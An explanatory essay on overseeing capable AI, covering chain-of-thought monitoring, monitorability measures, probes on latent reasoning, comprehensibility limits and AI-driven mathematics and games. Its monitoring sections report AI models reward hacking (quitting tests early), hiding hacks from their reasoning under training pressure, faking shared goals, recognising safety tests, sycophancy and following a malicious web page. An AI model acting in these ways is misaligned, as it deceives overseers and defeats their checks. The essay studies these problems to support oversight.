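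Models might also stop reasoning in readable language as training continues. They learn it from human writing, but further training that rewards only right answers does not specifically reward keeping it, and in earlier experiments models had drifted away from legible English under such training. OpenAI checked for this in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Overseers' ability to infer the models' behaviour from their reasoning rose early in training and then stayed about level. This is reassuring for training on the scale of 2025, but two runs can't rule out a decline in much larger ones.

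The weakest of the five premises is that a harmful purpose would show up in the text. Because the network has a limited number of layers, some of the reasoning behind a hard task must pass through the text, but not necessarily the part that reveals the purpose. An adviser could write pages of sensible reasoning about bed numbers without ever writing down its reason for preferring Ward 6. Korbak and colleagues accept that this is possible even on hard tasks.

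No hospital has the staff to read thousands of pages of an AI adviser's reasoning, so the reader is usually another AI, called a *monitor*. It flags suspicious reasoning, and the developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, GPT-4o successfully monitored a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. One such hack was to quit the tests early so that the program seemed to pass. According to Naru News' explainer *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only the actions caught this hack 60% of the time, and one that also read the reasoning caught it 95% of the time. OpenAI later found that extra thinking time improved a monitor's judgments more when the monitor could read the reasoning.

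### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write out its reasoning. It may *need* to, because it can't do the task otherwise, or it may only *tend* to, as a person might mutter while doing an easy sum.

Readable reasoning has helped developers spot problems. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and one that had been tricked by a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Developers have also found signs that a model was pretending to share their goals or had recognised that it was in a safety test.

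But this tendency may not last, because a model might learn that someone is reading its reasoning, or a penalty for length might teach it to leave things out. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

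How much a hospital can conclude from a clean record depends on the kind of reasoning recorded. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 recommendations, the adviser is just following a hunch that a senior doctor mentioned. If its reasoning mentions the hunch in a quarter of those cases, the hospital can identify 5 of them. Of the 95 recommendations with a clean record, meaning no mention of the hunch, 15 still rest on it. That is about 16%, only slightly below the 20% the hospital started with. If the reasoning mentioned the hunch in 95% of those cases, only 1 of the 81 recommendations with a clean record would rest on it.

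Tasks that need written reasoning should be closer to the 95%. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by some of the same Google DeepMind team, which found that models struggled to evade a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. According to Naru News, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that changed it.

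If a bank's model favoured applicants for a reason it never wrote down, a regulator who read its reasoning would be misinformed. This is a serious objection to treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation.

Defenders of monitoring reply that the text only has to contain the reasoning a dangerous act would require, even if it isn't a full and accurate account. A model can copy a hint without mentioning it because copying takes almost no reasoning. Planning a break-in to a company's computers over several days would take much more, and the model might need to write some of it down. On this view, the hint experiment measured whether models tend to write down their reasoning, but didn't test whether they need to do so for harder tasks.

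The reply works for elaborate schemes but not for small influences. *Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, takes no planning. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general, but much less so on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about sycophancy shows in the text. At the hospital, a monitor might well catch a long plan to falsify patient counts, but it would be much less likely to notice that the adviser had recommended weekend phone calls because the head of discharge planning seemed to like them.

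Researchers also cannot yet measure faithfulness directly, because they would have to compare the text with the model's true internal process, which nobody can read well enough. Many have therefore moved to *monitorability*, which OpenAI defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by setting up cases where they already know how the model behaved.

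### Legibility and coverage

A test that takes little effort to run can show whether readable reasoning is starting to disappear. Emmons and colleagues score two properties of the reasoning, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's final output.

If a question is in English, a complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A clear English sentence that skips to the last line of a calculation gets full marks for legibility but only half marks for coverage. Wrong turns don't lower either score, as long as the reader can follow them and the necessary steps appear somewhere.

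The team used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score the chains of thought. They tested this scorer by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Scrambling the words or rewriting them in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50%, and deleting steps cut the coverage score. They then scored five reasoning models on difficult science, maths and puzzle questions. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly, since a failed attempt may be muddled because the model lacks ability, not because it has stopped writing its reasoning down.

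All five models scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage, but there were still lapses. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, or wrote that it remembered a result from a textbook. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations it would have needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally argued for one solution and then gave a completely different one.

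These scores describe how models write when they have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say developers also need to test models that are trying to evade a monitor. The scorer may be another weakness, because a capable AI may fill in a gap without noticing it, even when the gap would confuse a nurse or a manager.

High scores also don't guarantee that anyone understands the plan. The workers' argument for sending returning patients to Ward 6 would score 4 on both scales, but its readers still wouldn't know about the ward's software.

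### What developers give up to keep the text readable

Three design choices help to keep reasoning readable, and each has a price:

| Design choice | What developers give up |
|---|---|
| Text is the only channel between one stretch of reasoning and the next. | Cheaper reasoning in fewer, denser steps. |
| No reward or penalty depends on how the reasoning reads. | A direct way to correct bad reasoning, or to make it shorter and tidier. |
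| A smaller model thinks for longer. | Computing power, time and sometimes a little capability. |

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them against other considerations when deciding what to train or release. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. It might also reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning to get a model that behaved much better.

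### Can anyone oversee latent reasoning?

The case for keeping text as the only channel would be weaker if overseers had another way to see what a latent model was doing. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by adding the correct answer to a question as a hint, in the form of a user's suggestion. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. They used correct hints because a wrong answer that matched the hint would usually be enough to reveal that the model had relied on it. Some of the models made little use of hints, so the team first trained them all to use them.

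One kind of monitor read the text the model produced. Another, a *probe*, was a small classifier that took the network's internal numbers as input while the network wrote the answer. The scores use the same scale as the pneumonia models' scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In maths, when a model relied on a hint, its written reasoning ended at a different number from its answer in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it didn't. A monitor trained to read this reasoning scored about 0.92, but a probe also scored about 0.9 on the latent models, which wrote no reasoning.

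Everyday questions were harder to monitor from text, because a model can invent plausible support for almost any answer. Contradictions appeared in only 26% of cases where the model had relied on a hint, and the trained reader's score fell to 0.68. A probe scored higher, about 0.81 for the model that reasoned in text and 0.91 for the one trained with CODI. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text.

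The probes were less reliable when the team tested them on a different set of everyday questions. The text model's score fell from about 0.81 to 0.76, CODI's from 0.91 to 0.74, and SIM-CoT's from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Turning the latent states back into words didn't solve the problem either. In maths this often recovered numbers from the calculation, but on everyday questions SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative fragment, beginning with "People", every time.

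So an overseer can still detect some behaviour without the text, at least in a very small model and when the behaviour takes little reasoning. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. The hospital could train one to detect plans that rely on observation status, but not the problem with Ward 6, because nobody knows that problem exists. Someone who reads the adviser's written reasoning might notice a strange sentence about Ward 6 without looking for it. The hospital can also read the text on its own, but it would probably need the developer's help to examine the network.

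### Why developers are told to leave the reasoning alone

When a monitor finds a model planning to cheat, developers can penalise such plans in training. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a light version of this produced more capable and better-behaved agents. According to Naru News's summary of the research, stronger pressure made cheating less common but did not end it, and the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. A penalty on the text can teach a model to stop cheating or to stop writing about it, and the training does not distinguish between the two.

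Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, describes a similar effect in a small training run where the reward process had access to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the text therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence comes from a single pair of runs.

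Training can also put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to give attractive answers may make its reasoning more attractive too. People who see the reasoning while rating an answer may be influenced by it. And a developer that uses a monitor to find and fix flaws in its training tasks may, over many rounds, end up keeping the models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. The hospital's choice among four advisers raised the same difficulty.

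Some of the pressure is accidental. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that decides not to train on the reasoning also has to check that its software isn't doing so anyway.

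The rule also conflicts with process supervision, which uses the overseer's judgment to shape the reasoning. The rule keeps that judgment away from the reasoning so that the text stays informative. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision could improve models' behaviour so much that a strict rule against it would be a mistake.

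A developer could partly avoid the choice by separating the adviser's proposals from its private reasoning. The head of discharge planning would rate each proposed step, as in MONA, without considering the reasoning behind it. A monitor would read that reasoning, but its findings would not be used in training. Training on the proposals would still put indirect pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes both. The hospital would also have to accept that if it saw the adviser planning something objectionable, it could not use training to remove that reasoning.

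*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines another idea, training models to be easier to monitor. Such training needs a measure of success, and a model may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming easier to monitor. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their own legibility and coverage scores.

### Paying for a model that is easier to read

OpenAI's study of monitorability, which the company also published as a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*, puts a price on readable reasoning. It used 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, of three types:

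- In some, the researchers changed something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and asked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the behaviour had changed.
- In others, they chose problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that yields only to certain theorems, and asked the monitor which one the model had used.
- In the rest, they measured a property of the result, such as whether a program cheated on its tests, and asked the monitor to predict it.

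A monitor that flagged everything would catch every cheat and be useless. The study's score, the squared *g-mean*, deals with this by multiplying two rates:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of innocent cases left alone

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheats and clears 80% of the honest programs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. The researchers then trained a family of models of different sizes, with about a hundred times as much computation going into the initial training of the largest as of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that thought for a long time could roughly match the capability of a large model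 that thought briefly, and its behaviour was easier to predict from its reasoning. This is probably because a small network can do less between one token and the next, so more of the work has to appear in the text.

OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for the extra computing power that the small model needs and for the small loss of capability that comes with choosing it. As a hypothetical example of that loss, suppose the hospital's large adviser gets 70% of test cases right when it thinks briefly. With ten times as much computing power, the hospital could let the large adviser think longer and get 76% right, or switch to a small adviser that thinks much longer and gets 74% right. If it chooses the small adviser, the hospital gives up two percentage points of accuracy for reasoning it can monitor more easily.

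Accepting that tax is a deliberate comprehensibility limit. The hospital could easily accept it for a discharge policy that it reviews once a month. An adviser that assigns beds in an emergency department has less time to think, and OpenAI's measure of the tax leaves out waiting time. The size of the tax is also uncertain, because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. They measured capability only on maths, science and programming, the same subjects the models were trained on.

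Some of the benefit is available without replacing the model. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave its new reasoning to the monitor. This generally improved the monitor's predictions, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. A hospital could save such questions for recommendations that already looked odd. It would need to see the new reasoning as well as the replies, because the replies revealed less and helped the monitor less on their own.

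## Why people may need to understand AI work in order to steer it

Overseers read an AI's reasoning to catch errors and sabotage. Suppose there are none to catch because the hospital's adviser is honest, its forecasts are accurate, and its strange package of discharge days and ward assignments keeps patients healthier, even when observation stays are counted. Some supporters of a comprehensibility limit would still hesitate, because the people who run the hospital might no longer be able to steer it.

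Steering means choosing among courses of action, and changing course when circumstances or aims change. The argument has four premises:

1. To steer, people need to know what their options are, what each would lead to and why it would work.
2. AI work can outrun people's understanding even if every result is correct and no system is hostile.
3. People who keep acting on work they don't understand lose the ability to steer, even if they keep the right to.
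4. That ability is worth more than the improvements they would give up to keep it.

Suppose the hospital adopts the package and readmissions fall. A year later, a budget cut closes one of the wards involved. If the head of discharge planning had chosen phone calls instead, she would know what to protect, because the calls work when a nurse who knows about medicines spots a mix-up. With the package, she doesn't know whether the closed ward mattered. She can ask the adviser for a new package, and it will give her a good one, which she can accept or refuse, but she would have no basis for refusing.

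The first premise is a strong claim. If the adviser offered three packages with accurate forecasts of readmissions, costs and staff hours, she could pick one without knowing why any of them works. That is enough for many decisions, but not when the forecasts omit something she cares about. Suppose one package works by sending patients home only on days when a relative can collect them. If she knew that, she would think of the patients who have no relatives nearby. The adviser could have forecast what would happen to them, but only with information that this mattered to her, and she might not have thought about it herself until she saw how the package worked.

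The fourth premise is a value judgment, and for a single hospital it looks weak. If the package saved fifty lives a year, few patients would want the hospital to give it up so that its managers could stay in charge. The premise is more plausible if people lose control of most institutions at once and can't get it back.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. People exert this influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also have it simply because these systems need them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money to spend, strikes would lose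 their force, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits.

In the milder version of this future, the economy grows and people may even become richer, but more of its activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher version, markets become too fast and complex for anyone to make informed decisions about them or regulate them effectively. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence.

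Most of the argument is about machines replacing people, and incomprehension is only one part of it, so a comprehensibility limit would prevent only some of the loss of influence. A nurse may understand why a hospital has replaced her with software and still be unable to do anything about it. The argument is also a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Still, Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that influence can fade without an enemy, which is what the second and third premises require.

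One mechanism they describe directly affects people's ability to understand AI work. When firms and workers expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to spend money or years learning it. A hospital that expects its AI adviser to plan every discharge will probably stop training discharge planners. After the current head retires, her successor may never have planned a discharge, and he will not understand proposals that she would have understood in a minute. The hospital could still adopt a comprehensibility limit then, but very few proposals would pass.

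Programmers already know a version of this problem. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) is named for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Measures of a team's speed don't show this gap.

### A counterexample that was easy to check

Mathematics in 2026 is an unusually clean test of the steering argument, because a computer can check a proof completely and nobody worries about hostile intent in a proof. Any trouble that remains must come from people not understanding the work.

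The Jacobian conjecture was a well-known problem about polynomial maps, which are rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how such a rule stretches space around a point. If it isn't zero, different inputs near that point give different outputs, so the rule can be undone there. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule can be undone completely, so no two inputs share an output.

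Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post on X in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in July 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement. The rule takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, its three outputs are

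u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A student could check with pen and paper that the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0).

Finding the counterexample was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted the next day on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counted 1,299 terms in the determinant that have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Presented this way, he wrote, the construction looks like "a massive miracle", and a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

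Other people had by then worked out a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms as an exercise for himself. The central idea is multiplication. The product

(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

can come from multiplying (t − 1) by the other two factors together, or (t − 2) by the other two, or (t − 3) by the other two. Three different pairs of inputs therefore give one output, and someone who sees only the product can't tell which pair produced it. But if she already knows roughly which factor stood alone, and the factors change only a little, she can still pick it out. Multiplication can thus be undone locally but not completely, which is the combination that a counterexample needs.

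This construction has too many dimensions, so the last step is to cut a three-dimensional slice whose inputs behave like ordinary three-dimensional space. Of the essentially three kinds of slice to try, one works. Tao verified this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later explained why the formula contains the particular products of *x*, *y* and *z* that it does, but they could not explain the coefficients of those products.

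### What people can do with a result they don't understand

People can do quite a lot with a mathematical result even if they don't understand its proof. Nobody needs to spend another year trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Mathematicians had already shown that many other statements follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so all of those now hold too, even though hardly anyone can read the proof of the hypothesis. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that building on machine-checked proofs expands the mathematical toolkit. He wrote one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on the website Proofs and Prompts.

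The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday, in *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete?*, that there is an argument for throwing away an AI proof written in ordinary language if people can't understand it, and asking instead for a formal proof that a computer can check.

Checking a result helps much less with deciding what to do next. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and a mathematician deciding whether to spend the next few years on it learns almost nothing from calculating that a determinant is −2. Tao's explanation gives her things to try, such as multiplying polynomials of other degrees or investigating why only one kind of slice worked.

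Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack a crucial piece of understanding can't work out what they need to know. A non-mathematician who brings a question to a mathematician is therefore probably not asking the one whose answer would help most. His example of an answer without understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Cohn writes that even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it fully, and it has had much less effect than a proof should. A computer check could settle whether Mochizuki was right, but it wouldn't help anyone else use his ideas.

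Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, went further in their September 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field. The medallists, including Tao, call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. AI can now produce the solution without that process. The hospital's official readmission rate stopped being a good measure in much the same way, once people found out how to lower it without improving care.

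Mathematicians are partly responsible for the emphasis on output. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent on Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long judged researchers by their publication lists. He finds it odd to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says that understanding is not always the goal. Some mathematicians want above all to understand, and solve problems as a means to that, while others care most about solving problems and value understanding because it helps. He doesn't think either temperament is wrong.

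His objection also applies outside mathematics. A hospital doesn't exist to understand readmissions, just as a problem-solver doesn't exist to write textbooks, so if understanding were valuable only for its own sake, a hospital could reasonably do without it. The steering argument therefore depends on Cohn's claim that people who don't understand a subject ask the wrong questions about it. That seems right in many cases, but Cohn supports it with history and examples, and nobody has measured how much worse people's questions become.

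### People already steer experts they don't understand

A patient can decide whether to have an operation without following her surgeon's reasoning, and ministers direct engineers whose calculations they couldn't check. Nguyen gives examples from mathematics, where researchers routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. He also points out that GPS lets anyone find their position without expertise.

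In all these cases, though, somebody understands the work. The patient can ask a second surgeon, and the people who wrote each part of the classification could answer questions about it. The surgeon also has reasons to listen, because she needs patients, colleagues and a licence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken this kind of dependence.

Aspirin complicates this reply. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They could still decide when to use it because they had learned from experience what each dose did and which patients it harmed. Knowing what something does can therefore sometimes replace knowing why. But aspirin stayed the same during those years. If an adviser changed its package every month, the hospital would not have time to learn about each version this way.

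So the argument still holds, but it supports a weaker limit. Patients and most staff don't have to understand the package, as long as someone they can question and hold responsible does, or the hospital has enough experience with the package to know when it fails.

### When checking might be enough

Checking works well in mathematics because the statement being checked is exact. When people can state an aim that precisely, as they can for a program that sorts a list, they might steer the AI by setting the aim and let it choose the method.

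Somebody still has to choose the aim of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his theorems that was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of that kind should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. A proof checker can only be used after somebody has done this.

People also revise their aims, often because of what they learn while pursuing them. Suppose the hospital aims to cut true readmissions by a fifth, and the staff read the records of forty patients who came back. They find that several live alone and return because they are frightened at night. The hospital might then decide that it cares more about finding these patients some company than about preventing their readmission. If the adviser had hit the target by a method nobody understood, the staff would not have learned this, and the hospital would have kept its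 old aim.

An AI could also suggest better aims, and it might well have noticed the lonely patients first. The managers would then have to understand why the new aim was better, which may be much easier than understanding a plan with hundreds of moving parts. Checking therefore seems sufficient where people can state an aim exactly and have little reason to change it. This is true of much programming and engineering, but not of most things a hospital board discusses.

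### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most hopeful objection is that an AI could find a method that nobody understands, and people could then learn it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the self-taught chess program AlphaZero.

The researchers searched AlphaZero for *concepts*, meaning small units of useful knowledge. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, choosing directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero selected from those it rejected. They then discarded any concept that also appeared in human games or that another AI could not learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which it mattered and used AlphaZero's move as the solution.

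Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below, took part in three stages:

1. They tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles.
3. They tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per stage | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
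|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop past e3 to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. In one continuation, White can then safely give up its queen for two lesser pieces. After reading the calculations, the grandmaster explained why the detour was strong. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but later solved two of the four new ones.

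This is better evidence of understanding than an ability to repeat AlphaZero's moves, since the second set of positions was new, but it is still very little evidence. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no control group because every player studied the calculations. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept behind it, then missed the move in a new puzzle on the same concept. Players also sometimes mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

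Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their experiment supports this only for the concepts they taught, which they had selected for being teachable. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge failed the test for teachability, or whether people weaker than the world's best players could have learned the concepts that passed.

### A limit that rises as people learn

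Even so, the study gives a good reason not to treat a comprehensibility limit as fixed. The hospital could set the strange package aside rather than reject it for good, have two of its planners study it with the adviser's help, and adopt it once they could predict which patients it would not help. If they succeeded, the hospital would have lost some months of better care, which may be serious but is a smaller loss than never using the package.

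People can understand a discovery quickly when it is small. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and Tao published his account of it a day after the announcement. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. The Riemann proof may take far longer to understand. Cohn finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless complications. He also thinks that no explanation is enough on its own, because people understand an idea deeply only by exploring it for themselves.

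In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports that Tao calls the digestion of a proof "subjective and human-paced". AI discovery isn't limited to that pace. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. If the hospital's adviser found ten useful but puzzling measures a month, and the staff could work through two, 96 would be waiting after a year. If the staff worked twice as fast, 72 would still be waiting. The limit would rise throughout the year, but the gap between what the adviser could do and what the hospital let it do would still grow.

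The hospital could use the adviser's forecasts to identify the most valuable measures and shorten the delay for those by studying them first. If two of the first ten accounted for most of the benefit, the hospital would get most of it within a month or so. It might still miss a measure whose value depended on something nobody had thought to forecast.

All this assumes that somebody at the hospital can still learn. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that, when hiring and training people, mathematics departments rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, which show what a person understands. Similarly, the hospital could keep training discharge planners, and let them plan some discharges themselves, even after the adviser has become better at it than they are.

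## What the limit costs in capability

If a hospital lets its planners do work that an adviser does better, some patients will go home with worse plans. A comprehensibility limit similarly leads to worse results wherever an AI is better than the people who oversee it. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, in Seoul in March 2016.

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Most professionals would not have considered it. Lee took unusually long to answer, and resigned 174 moves later. Nobody can say how much the move contributed to the win. One professional who found it intriguing also called Lee's reply "exquisite", and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the end.

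### Would the proposals have allowed move 37?

Suppose a top professional had overseen AlphaGo under each of the main proposals for a limit:

| Rule | What would have happened to move 37 |
|---|---|
| The overseer must see the point of a move before AlphaGo plays it. | She would probably have refused it. |
| The overseer must accept AlphaGo's justification for the move. | She would have allowed it only if AlphaGo could convince her. |
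| A move earns only the overseer's advance approval in training, as in MONA. | AlphaGo would almost certainly not have learned it. |
| The program plays what the overseer would approve after long thought, like Christiano's Arthur. | AlphaGo could have played it, if it had predicted that experts would come to admire it. |
| The program divides its thinking into small questions that people could answer. | A large enough tree might have found it, perhaps without any worker seeing why it was good. |
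| The program plays well for the same reasons people do, as Conjecture proposes. | AlphaGo could not have played it unless human reasoning also led there. |
| The program reasons in readable text. | The rule allows the move but not AlphaGo, which reasoned in numbers. |

The second row depends on what a justification can contain. AlphaGo chose its moves by exploring possible continuations and estimating its chance of winning from the resulting positions. It could have shown the overseer these continuations, but she would also have had to agree with its estimates. According to one of AlphaGo's creators, the program estimated a high chance of winning from about halfway through that same game, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

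Other odd moves were easier to justify. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. An overseer who knows this can see why it might play a move that looks slack when it is ahead, even if she can't follow the calculation.

A limit on outputs would have blocked only one of AlphaGo's moves here, and only until experts had studied it, but a limit on the training signal would have weakened AlphaGo much more. AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million moves by strong amateurs, then played tens of millions of games against itself, in which it was rewarded for winning. Under MONA it could have kept the first stage, but in the second a move would not have been rewarded for a win a hundred moves later.

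### Could a limited system do anything that matters?

A Go program that plays only moves a professional understands can still be a strong one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, an essay that the research institute MIRI has republished in a later edition, argues that a similar restriction would make AI too weak for its most important job. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone if developers build it by current methods. His argument against relying on checkable outputs has four steps:

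1. A weak, safe AI does not stop somebody else from building a stronger and dangerous one.
2. Somebody must therefore use AI for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to prevent that.
3. People can't carry out such an act today, so the AI would have to rely on knowledge they lack.
4. Without that knowledge, people can't work out all the consequences of the AI's plan before it runs.

He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to make the world safe. His example of the power required is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he doesn't recommend doing so. He argues that harmlessness alone isn't enough, because a sponge is harmless but can't make the world safe.

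Yudkowsky compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know. They could switch it on and feel the air, but Yudkowsky replies that nobody can safely try out a plan whose failure would kill everyone. The comparison is therefore strongest for actions that people can't first test on a small scale, and weaker for something like a hospital discharge plan, which can be tried on one ward.

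The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker than it looks, because people can often understand things they could not have invented. Yudkowsky's standard is also very strict. He asks whether people could "fully understand all the effects" of an AI's actions, but nobody understands all the effects of even a nurse's phone call. Barrett and colleagues would require only enough understanding to make the decision. But a looser standard could permit a plan with one harmful effect that nobody noticed, and an AI trying to deceive its overseers would look for such a plan.

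The first two premises assume that safety has to come from one enormous act. Many smaller contributions, such as better computer security and tools for monitoring AI, might together make AI safe enough, and people could check each of them. Governments might also agree to restrict dangerous systems. Yudkowsky replies that restraint by the most powerful developers only delays the danger, because chips and know-how keep spreading to weaker ones.

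### Is checking easier than producing?

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano said that he disliked the idea of pivotal acts, and that the claim that people couldn't check them was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that he could never have had. Testing whether a quantum computer works is far easier than building one. Someone who commissions software can try it out, ask for a clear explanation and require good tests. A later forum post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, names this belief as the most likely source of its author's disagreement with Christiano.

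Critics in the discussion of Christiano's reply raised three difficulties:

- A checker has to know what to look for. A customer who can't program may test whether the software works, but not think to ask whether anyone else could modify it.
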